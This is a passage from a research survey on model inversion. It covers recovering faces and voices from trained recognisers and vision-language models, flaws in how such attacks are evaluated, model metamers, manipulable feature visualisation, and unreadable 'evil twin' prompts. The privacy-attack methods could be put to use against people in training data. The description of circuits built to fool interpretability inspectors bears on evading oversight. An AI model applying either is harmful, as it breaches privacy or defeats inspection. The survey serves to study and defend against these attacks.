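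∇ log pₖ = wₖ − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p₄₀w₄₀)

The search adds the person's weight picture and subtracts the average of everyone's, so the result shows how the person differs from the others in the collection. The search took about six steps and 1.4 seconds, while the two deeper networks took about 12 and 22 minutes.

The attack can sometimes work without the model's weights, by estimating the gradient pixel by pixel from the confidences. This takes about 20,600 queries per step for pictures with 10,304 pixels. For softmax regression, the attack took about a minute and gave pictures that looked identical to those recovered with the weights. For the deeper networks, the researchers estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days per face.

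Rounding the confidences to the nearest 0.05 stopped this version of the attack from producing a recognisable face. A small change to one pixel rarely changes a rounded confidence, so the estimated gradient is mostly zero. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding. A later method, BREP-MI, needs only the predicted name, not the confidences.

The attack recovers a likeness rather than a photograph, but it can still be a serious breach of privacy because a likeness may be enough to recognise a stranger.

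### Voices from a speaker recogniser

In *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to voices. They attacked SincNet, a network that identifies 462 speakers from raw sound waves. One part filters the sound, another computes a voiceprint of 2,048 numbers, and a final layer turns the voiceprint into a probability for each speaker. They assumed white-box access to the network and knowledge of the target speaker's label.

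The researchers ran two kinds of search, one over the sound wave and one over the voiceprint. Both minimised 1 minus the probability of the chosen speaker. SincNet processes 200 milliseconds of sound at a time, or 3,200 values. The standard attack optimises each of these pieces separately. The researchers' new version, sliding model inversion, moves forward by 500 values after each search, so every new piece begins with 2,700 values that the search has already optimised.

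An attack counted as successful if SincNet assigned the result to the right speaker. The success rate depended heavily on the starting sound:

| Starting sound | Standard attack | Sliding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (all zeros) | 0.65% | 8.87% |
| Brown noise | 5.84% | 31.82% |
| Random values, Gumbel distribution | 54.76% | 89.83% |
| Random values, Laplace distribution | 54.33% | 90.48% |
| Recording of another speaker | 6.28% | 22.73% |
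| The same kind of recording with noise added | 52.60% | 90.26% |

In the best result, SincNet identified 418 of the 462 speakers (90.48%). But Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered audio does not necessarily sound like speech and would not fool a listener. The last two rows also suggest that the search does not recover voices, because real speech was a poor starting point until the researchers added noise. SincNet may have been responding to noise-like patterns that have little to do with how a person sounds.

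The researchers also measured the distance between the voiceprints of the recovered and original sounds. This distance averaged 0.752 for the most successful attack, about four times the average of 0.192 between recordings of the same speaker. The voiceprints also come from SincNet, so neither measure is independent of the attacked model. A separately trained recogniser or listeners who know the speakers would give better evidence.

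The search over voiceprints reached 100%, but this task is much easier because the search has to satisfy only the final layer. That layer turns 2,048 numbers into 462 scores, so many different voiceprints fit each speaker. The recovered voiceprints were even further from the originals, at 0.84, but they still seemed to retain the speaker's sex.

In a last experiment, Pizzi and colleagues gave the recovered voiceprints and sounds to a speech synthesiser that imitates voices. The voiceprints produced no recognisable speakers. The sounds produced "a few good quality spoofed audio samples" that resembled the original speaker, which the researchers judged by listening informally. The synthesiser can make almost any input sound like natural speech, so the resemblance needs a blind test with other voices for comparison.

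The attack is a security problem even if nobody would recognise the voice. A noise that SincNet identifies as a particular customer could open that customer's account if no human is listening. The noise would breach the customer's privacy only if it revealed something about their real voice.

### Faces that only the models recognise

Most studies of training-data inversion use a stricter test than Pizzi and colleagues did. They train a second recogniser on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as successful if that recogniser identifies it as the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that this test is not independent enough.

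Adversarial examples often transfer between networks that learned the same task from the same data. A search can therefore find a face that looks nothing like the target but contains patterns that both the attacked network and an evaluation network associate with the target's name. Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not show the target and gave them to evaluation networks. The networks gave between 74% and 98% of them the target's name, depending on the attack and the network. When the researchers instead used ordinary photographs of other people and assigned each a name at random, the networks gave fewer than 1% the assigned name.

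For a better test, they used Gemini 2.0, a general vision-language model from Google that had not learned the recogniser's task. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs and asked whether it was the same person. They repeated this for 27 combinations of attack, target network and training data. These are some of the results, with the photographs that trained the face generator used in the search:

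| Attack and private photographs | Generator's photographs | Success, evaluation network | Success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |

In the PPA example, the evaluation network accepted 94.6% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90.1% of those that Gemini rejected. Its reported success rate combines the two:

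0.284 × 0.946 + 0.716 × 0.901 ≈ 0.269 + 0.645 = 0.914

Gemini classified about 70% of the apparent successes as failures. No attack reached an 80% success rate when evaluated with Gemini, although several had exceeded 90% in the standard test.

The standard test can also favour the wrong defence. One defence trains only the later layers of the recogniser on private photographs, and another removes some of the connections that skip layers. Under the standard test, 34% of attacks succeeded against the first defence and 43% against the second. When Gemini was used to evaluate the attacks instead, the figures were 25% and 19%.

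Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. In another comparison with human judgement, the standard test accepted 44% of the failures and Gemini accepted 15%. The standard test therefore counts many failures as successes whether people or Gemini are the judge, but how much it exaggerates success is uncertain, because 44% is lower than most of the error rates calculated with Gemini as the judge.

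### What the face generator adds

Earlier attacks on neural networks had given unconvincing pictures, even when the networks were simple, according to *The Secret Revealer* (2020). It introduced the approach that most later attacks follow. The attacker first trains a face generator G on public photographs, or downloads one, and then searches over its latent code w instead of the pixels:

w* = the w that minimises −log P(name | G(w)) + λ × (penalty for implausible faces)

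The generator acts as a learned prior, one of several kinds described in the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024). If the recogniser has learned only that a person has a beard and heavy eyebrows, the generator still has to draw a nose, a mouth and skin. It bases these on the faces it was trained on, and nothing in the finished picture shows that they were invented.

IFGMI's success depends heavily on the generator. Against the same recogniser, its success rate as judged by Gemini was 34.5% with a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of modern photographs, but 1.6% with one trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces from works of art. The evaluation network still accepted 72.5% of the images made with the MetFaces generator.

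A better generator can also make the pictures more realistic without making them more accurate. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model as the prior and lowered the Fréchet distance to real photographs by 20% on average, but realistic faces of strangers would also lower that distance. They describe the attack's accuracy as competitive with earlier methods.

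A convincing but wrong reconstruction can harm people who were never in the training data. Investigators or harassers who treat it as a portrait may pick out someone who happens to resemble the generated face. A useful control would be to repeat the attack on a recogniser trained without the target's photographs. If judges matched the resulting faces to the target equally often, the resemblance could not have come from those photographs.

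### Vision-language models

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models reveal faces from their training data. The researchers fine-tuned four existing models on photographs paired with the question "Who is the person in the image?" and the person's name. The photographs showed 530 people from the FaceScrub dataset and 1,000 from CelebA. The researchers invented names for the people from CelebA.

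The attacker has white-box access and knows the question and the name. The attack searches for faces using StyleGAN2, a face generator trained on FFHQ. The search starts with 2,000 random latent codes, keeps the 16 that best fit the name, optimises each for 70 steps and returns the best eight.

A name usually has several tokens, and not all of them depend equally on the picture. Once the model has produced "Candace Cameron", for example, it can guess "Bure" from the words alone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens for which the model pays more attention to the picture:

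loss = β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + … + βₘLₘ, where βᵢ = αᵢ / (α₁ + … + αₘ)

Lᵢ is the loss for token i, and αᵢ is the model's attention to the picture when it produces that token. Over three repetitions, Gemini accepted an average of 59.5% of the faces with these weights and 57.8% with equal weights.

The researchers judged the results with a separate face classifier, with Gemini and with people online. People and Gemini saw the reconstruction beside four real photographs and answered yes or no:

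| Attacked model and photographs | Face classifier | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, FaceScrub | 38% | 61% | 57% |
| MiniGPT-v2, FaceScrub | 15% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, FaceScrub | 13% | 32% | 54% |
| InternVL2.5, FaceScrub | 25% | 55% | 53% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, CelebA | 45% | 67% | 61% |

In the LLaVA tests on FaceScrub, the attacked model gave the right name for more than 95% of the final pictures, but people accepted only 57%. The evaluation classifier accepted even fewer, whereas Ho and colleagues had found that the usual evaluation networks accepted far too many. The results may differ because vision-language models are so unlike face classifiers that adversarial patterns transfer less easily between them.

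The human results can't show how much leaked without a comparison. They range only from 53% to 61%, although Gemini's range from 32% to 67%. People answering at random would say yes half the time, and they may accept a generated face because it looks the right age and sex. A useful comparison would be how often the same people accepted a generated face of somebody else. A line-up like the one from 2015 would also be harder to pass by chance.

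The paper reports 4,240 participants for FaceScrub and 8,000 for CelebA. Each figure is exactly eight times the number of people in that collection, so it is probably the number of reconstructions.

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the public versions of LLaVA-v1.6 and MiniGPT-v2, without first training them on private photographs. They show reconstructions of celebrities next to training photographs, and some of the pairs look alike. They give no success rate for this test. Celebrities probably appear in far more training pictures than a private person, so the examples are weak evidence about the risk to somebody with only a few photographs online.

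### When a model counts as anonymous

The NIST report on adversarial machine learning distinguishes data reconstruction, which recovers the content of training records, from membership inference, which only determines whether a particular record was among them. The report describes model inversion as reconstructing representatives of a class, such as a typical face for a name, and notes that this does not directly recover the training pictures. The results of Fredrikson and colleagues fit that description well.

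The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, addressed whether a model itself contains personal data under European data-protection law in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even though it stores weights instead of photographs or recordings. Such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anybody could extract personal data about the people in the training data from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident.

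Authorities must judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger protection than one that only a few employees can query. The opinion lists model inversion among the attacks that developers should test for.

A recognisable likeness linked to a name can identify someone, so a reconstructed face can leak personal data without being an exact copy of a training photograph. But a high score from an evaluation network does not prove a leak, because the face may resemble nobody in the training data. One failed attack does not prove that a model is anonymous either, because attackers can find better methods, as the tests of voice anonymisers showed.

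## What inverted inputs reveal about a model

Researchers also use inversion to study the model itself. An input found by the search shows how the model responds to that input, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model handles ordinary pictures, sounds and sentences, because the search can leave the range of ordinary inputs. The clearest findings concern what models ignore. Many networks that recognise objects or words respond to certain noise-like patterns in almost the same way as to a real photograph or recording.

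### Model metamers

Perception scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but a person cannot tell them apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to neural networks. A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural picture or sound but produces almost the same activations (the numbers a network computes) at a chosen stage. For the toy model that adds two numbers, (1, 4) and (2.5, 2.5) are metamers.

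A larger study followed from Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their program records the activations A of a natural picture or sound. It then starts from white noise and uses gradient descent on the input to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ stands for the activations of the changing input. The search takes 24,000 steps, and the largest permitted step halves every 3,000 steps. It deliberately uses no prior, because a prior could make the result look natural and hide what the network ignores. For speech, it adjusts the sound wave itself, so every result is a sound that people can play, unlike the spectrogram in Park's Whisper experiment.

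The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's much better than chance. They estimated chance by comparing a million random pairs of natural inputs. Their findings are therefore unlikely to be due to failed optimisation.

In the picture test, people saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or clock. In the speech test, they heard a two-second clip and chose the word spoken in the middle of the clip from a list of 793. About 20 people took part in each experiment, and nobody saw or heard both an original and its metamer.

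People identified about 89% of natural photographs and 86% of natural speech clips in earlier laboratory tests, and the online participants did about as well. For most models, they could also recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition then fell from stage to stage. For the last stages of the standard vision networks, it was close to the 6% expected from guessing, and many metamers looked like noise. Recognition of speech metamers also fell sharply at late stages, where they sounded like noise.

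The ten standard vision networks included CLIP and others trained on very large image datasets. Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two trained to rely less on texture and more on shape.

### What an unrecognisable metamer shows

Each stage of these networks uses only the results of earlier stages. If a photograph of a bear and a patch of static produce the same activations at one stage, they also produce the same activations at every later stage. A person sees a bear only in the photograph, so the network has discarded a difference that people need to recognise the bear.

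Metamers and adversarial examples reveal opposite mismatches between a model and people:

| Altered input | What a person perceives | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | the same thing as in the original | gives a different answer |
| Unrecognisable metamer | something quite different | computes almost the same activations |

It is useful for a recogniser to ignore some differences, such as whether a bear is in the shade or whose voice is saying a word. Researchers call this invariance. A good recogniser needs the same invariances as people, but late-stage metamers show that standard networks also have many that people don't.

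Training fixes a network's behaviour on natural inputs, but many different networks can agree on those inputs and differ on static. An inverted input that looks like static therefore does not show that the network treats photographs as noise, or that it recognises them by a method that would fail in ordinary use. Metamers that people can recognise don't prove much about a model either. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would produce metamers identical to the originals.

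### Making metamers recognisable

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made the metamers of every vision network they tried easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. For hearing models, adversarial changes to the cochleagram, a spectrogram modelled on the inner ear, worked better than changes to the sound wave. Even after adversarial training, metamers from the networks' late stages were harder to recognise than natural pictures and sounds.

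The researchers also tried the penalties that Mahendran and Vedaldi used to keep images smooth. These improved the metamers of a standard network, but less than adversarial training did.

Across 26 vision networks, those that better resisted adversarial examples tended to have more recognisable metamers, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and could have arisen by chance. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* also cites evidence that networks with this resistance still make different errors from people.

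Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard vision network. On average, the metamers other networks recognised best were also the ones people recognised best. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, rather than something any good recogniser must ignore.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, used this finding to improve the search for pictures that match a photograph's activations. They matched several networks at once, switching between them every ten steps, so that a pattern that suits only one network does little to lower the loss for the others. With four convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, even late-stage metamers stayed recognisable. The paper reports that other networks recognised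 on average 42% of late-stage metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

The same approach worked less well with transformers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified, so networks can classify a picture differently even when it looks natural.

Lukas and colleagues call the metamers from convolutional networks more human-like, but they did not test people. They rely partly on earlier agreement between people and other networks on metamers of single networks, which may not hold for pictures optimised to suit several networks at once. Networks with similar designs and training data could all respond to a pattern that means nothing to a person.

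Researchers cannot run gradient descent through a brain to find a person's metamers, so *MAME*, a method from 2025, uses feedback from human observers instead. Metamers are also useful for models that do not imitate perception. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies them to networks that process graphs, which are sets of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

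### Feature visualisation

Metamers imitate the activations of a natural input. Feature visualisation instead looks for an image that activates one part of a network as strongly as possible. If a(x) is the activation of a single unit for image x, the search looks for

x* = the x that maximises a(x)

An input optimised to activate a unit can show feathers even if the unit does not detect feathers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this happens.

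They started with Inception-V1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Suppose that its unit F responds to feathers and its unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. Three further units then combine the signals. In outline:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

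Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During a visualisation search, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but a search for the image that activates it most strongly produces a doughnut.

The classifier can easily tell photographs from the images produced during the search, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. It was right for 99.49% of test images. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer the visualisation of a different unit, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' visualisations show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

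In another method, which needed no classifier, the researchers added units to a different network, ResNet-50. These units stay inactive for natural images and switch on only at the unusually high activations that a visualisation search produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

A company could use such a trick to hide what its model does from an outside inspector who relies on feature visualisation. It would have to alter the model deliberately, however, and nothing suggests that ordinary training builds circuits like these. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared the activations that a visualisation of a category, such as cats, produces in each layer with those that photographs of cats produce, and put the result on a common scale:

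score = (r_visualisation − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Each r is a rank correlation between two sets of activations. The first is between a visualisation and a photograph of the same category, r_same is between two photographs of one category, and r_different is between photographs of different categories. With invented correlations of 0.30 for two cat photographs, 0.10 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.12 for a cat and the cat visualisation, the score would be 0.1.

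Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the scores were close to zero, meaning that the activations for a cat visualisation were about as different from those for real cats as the activations for aeroplanes were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

The researchers conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how a network processes natural images. This is a broad claim to base on the last-layer units of one network and one visualisation method. The visualisation does show something that activates the unit, even if it does so in an unusual way. But the test gives good reason not to assume that the network recognises real cats by the shapes in the visualisation.

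Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that does not depend on a particular network. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰, for x between 0 and 1, are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is only about 0.11. Someone who knows only where the extremes lie cannot tell whether the value at 0.8 is high or low. The same holds for neural networks in general, where they prove that knowing the most and least activating images cannot guarantee a better prediction of a new image's activation than guessing the midpoint of the range.

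The proof rules out a guarantee that feature visualisation is reliable, but the method may still give useful hints. A trained unit may behave more regularly than the worst case in the proof, but researchers need other evidence to know that. The paper therefore recommends using feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at natural images as well.

### Nonsense words that produce birds

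Text searches raise the same problem, because a prompt can work without making sense to anyone. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, claimed that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 seemed to have its own vocabulary. They found that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds and that "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" sometimes produced images of bugs or pests. They joined the two phrases with "eating" and interpreted the resulting prompt as "Birds eating bugs".

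The examples show that some nonsense strings have fairly stable effects, but "vocabulary" suggests that the strings also keep their meaning in new sentences, as words normally do. Daras and Dimakis describe their strings as often consistent alone but only sometimes consistent in combination.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Text-to-image models split unfamiliar words into known fragments, some of which also occur in the names of real things. For example, "Apoploe" begins like Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family. If such fragments are responsible, the complete phrase has no special meaning, and many other strings that contain them should also produce birds. Changing one fragment at a time could test this.

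The number of strings tried also matters. If each random string had a 2% chance of producing the same subject repeatedly, trying 200 would yield about four apparent words. Reporting the results for every string would show whether such examples are more common than expected by chance.

Even ordinary words do not have fixed roles in DALL·E 2. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) found that the model sometimes depicts both senses of an ambiguous noun in one picture, as if "bat" meant both the animal and the club. A single word may also change the properties of two different objects. These findings make a hidden language with stable meanings less plausible, though they are not direct evidence about the nonsense strings. They are also easier to interpret, because they come from prompts that people could actually write.

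### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, studied language models, whose behaviour is easier to compare because they assign a probability to every possible text. An evil twin is a prompt that people cannot understand but that makes a language model behave much as an ordinary prompt does. The search is a maximum-likelihood problem. If p is the original prompt, it looks for a prompt q that makes the texts the model writes from p as likely as possible:

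q* = the q that maximises the average of log P(text | q)

This is the same as minimising the average of log P(text | p) − log P(text | q), a gap that is zero only if both prompts give every text the same probability. If the original prompt leads to "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, the gap is about 0.03 for a twin that gives 70% and 30%, and about 0.83 for one that gives 20% and 80%.

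Melamed and colleagues report that many natural-language prompts have such twins and that the twins also work on other models. A twin that transfers cannot depend only on a peculiarity of the model used in the search. However, language models learn from much of the same text and may share associations that people do not notice, so an unreadable prompt could transfer without being meaningful.

Later work found that these prompts are less mysterious than they look. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) analysed machine-generated prompts for six language models of different sizes and families. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected what the model wrote. Human experts could also reliably pick out the most influential tokens afterwards. Some of the changes the researchers made to these prompts had similar effects on ordinary sentences.

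The last finding matters most for interpretation because it suggests that a language model processes unreadable prompts partly as it processes normal text, so studying them can reveal something about its normal behaviour. Inception-V1, by contrast, processed feature visualisations quite differently from photographs in most of its layers. Whether inverted inputs reveal how a model processes ordinary ones depends on the model and the search, so researchers have to test this each time.

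As with the soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues, it is a mistake to infer what a prompt does from how its tokens read. Removing or replacing a token and measuring the effect gives much better evidence.

### What CLIP associates with a prompt

Inverted images can show associations that nobody thought to look for. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* searched for images that match a text prompt and examined what else appeared in them. The images blended concepts from the prompt and showed gender biases. Some were sexually explicit even for harmless prompts, such as "a beautiful landscape" or text containing a celebrity's name.

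CLIP is the likely source of this content, because the search was given only the prompt and used no trained image generator. But the images do not show how strong CLIP's associations are. The search optimises for a very high score, so a weak association may be enough to push it towards explicit content once the rest of the image matches the prompt. The form of the search also affects the images, since Fort and Whitaker obtained both visual static and recognisable scenes from the same unmodified CLIP models.

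Ordinary photographs provide a way to check. To test for gender bias, one could collect pictures of women and men doing the same job in similar surroundings and compute

gap = average cos(T(p), V(women)) − average cos(T(p), V(men))

where T(p) is CLIP's embedding of a prompt such as "a nurse" and V gives the embeddings of the photographs. A positive gap means that CLIP matches the prompt more closely with women. The same calculation for "a person" gives a baseline. If the gap is 0.03 for "a nurse" and 0.01 for "a person", only 0.02 has to do with the job.

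For "a beautiful landscape", the test would compare ordinary landscape photographs with explicit ones. If the landscapes almost always scored higher, a photo search based on CLIP would be unlikely to return explicit pictures for that prompt. The inverted image would still matter to anyone who uses CLIP to guide an image generator, because guided generation, like inversion, searches for images with high scores.

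### Checks before drawing a conclusion

An inverted input contains traces of the noise or picture that the search started from. Repeating the search from independent starts helps separate these traces from what the model requires. If a feature appears in all ten of ten runs, we can be 95% confident that it would appear in at least 74% of further runs, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The runs should also vary the step size and the optimiser. Feather and colleagues found that changing the optimisation procedure affected how metamers looked, but people still recognised few of them.

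Any measurement made on a recovered input should also be made on a baseline input that carries no information about the target, such as a random one. For FLUX.1, random embeddings matched vocabulary tokens about as well as Park's optimised embeddings did.

Searches with a strong prior need a different baseline because the prior can supply detail that the model discarded. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* used a diffusion model to rebuild 100 photographs from the output of CLIP's image network. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 13.2 decibels, or a typical error of about 22% of the brightness range. To measure how much of the likeness came from CLIP, one could repeat each reconstruction using CLIP's output for a different photograph and see how much less it resembled the original.

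An inverted input that other models do not respond to probably reflects a peculiarity of the first model. If they do respond, the models share something, though it may be a pattern that people cannot perceive. Ho and colleagues found that a second face recogniser, trained on the same photographs as the first, accepted reconstructed faces even when they did not resemble the target. A model used for this test should therefore differ from the first in both design and training data.

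In a human test, the judges should not know the target and should see natural examples mixed in with the inverted ones. With 16 categories, someone guessing would name at least 5 of 25 pictures correctly only about 2% of the time. A score that high shows that the pictures carry some information about their categories, but not that they are clear. Feather and colleagues warn that people choosing from a short list can beat chance even on severely distorted images, so asking judges to describe freely what they see would be a stricter test.

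Checking a few examples cannot replace a full experiment. Before each experiment, Feather and colleagues made some metamers and judged them informally. The largest effects were obvious, but natural pictures and sounds varied so much that the researchers could not reliably predict the results.
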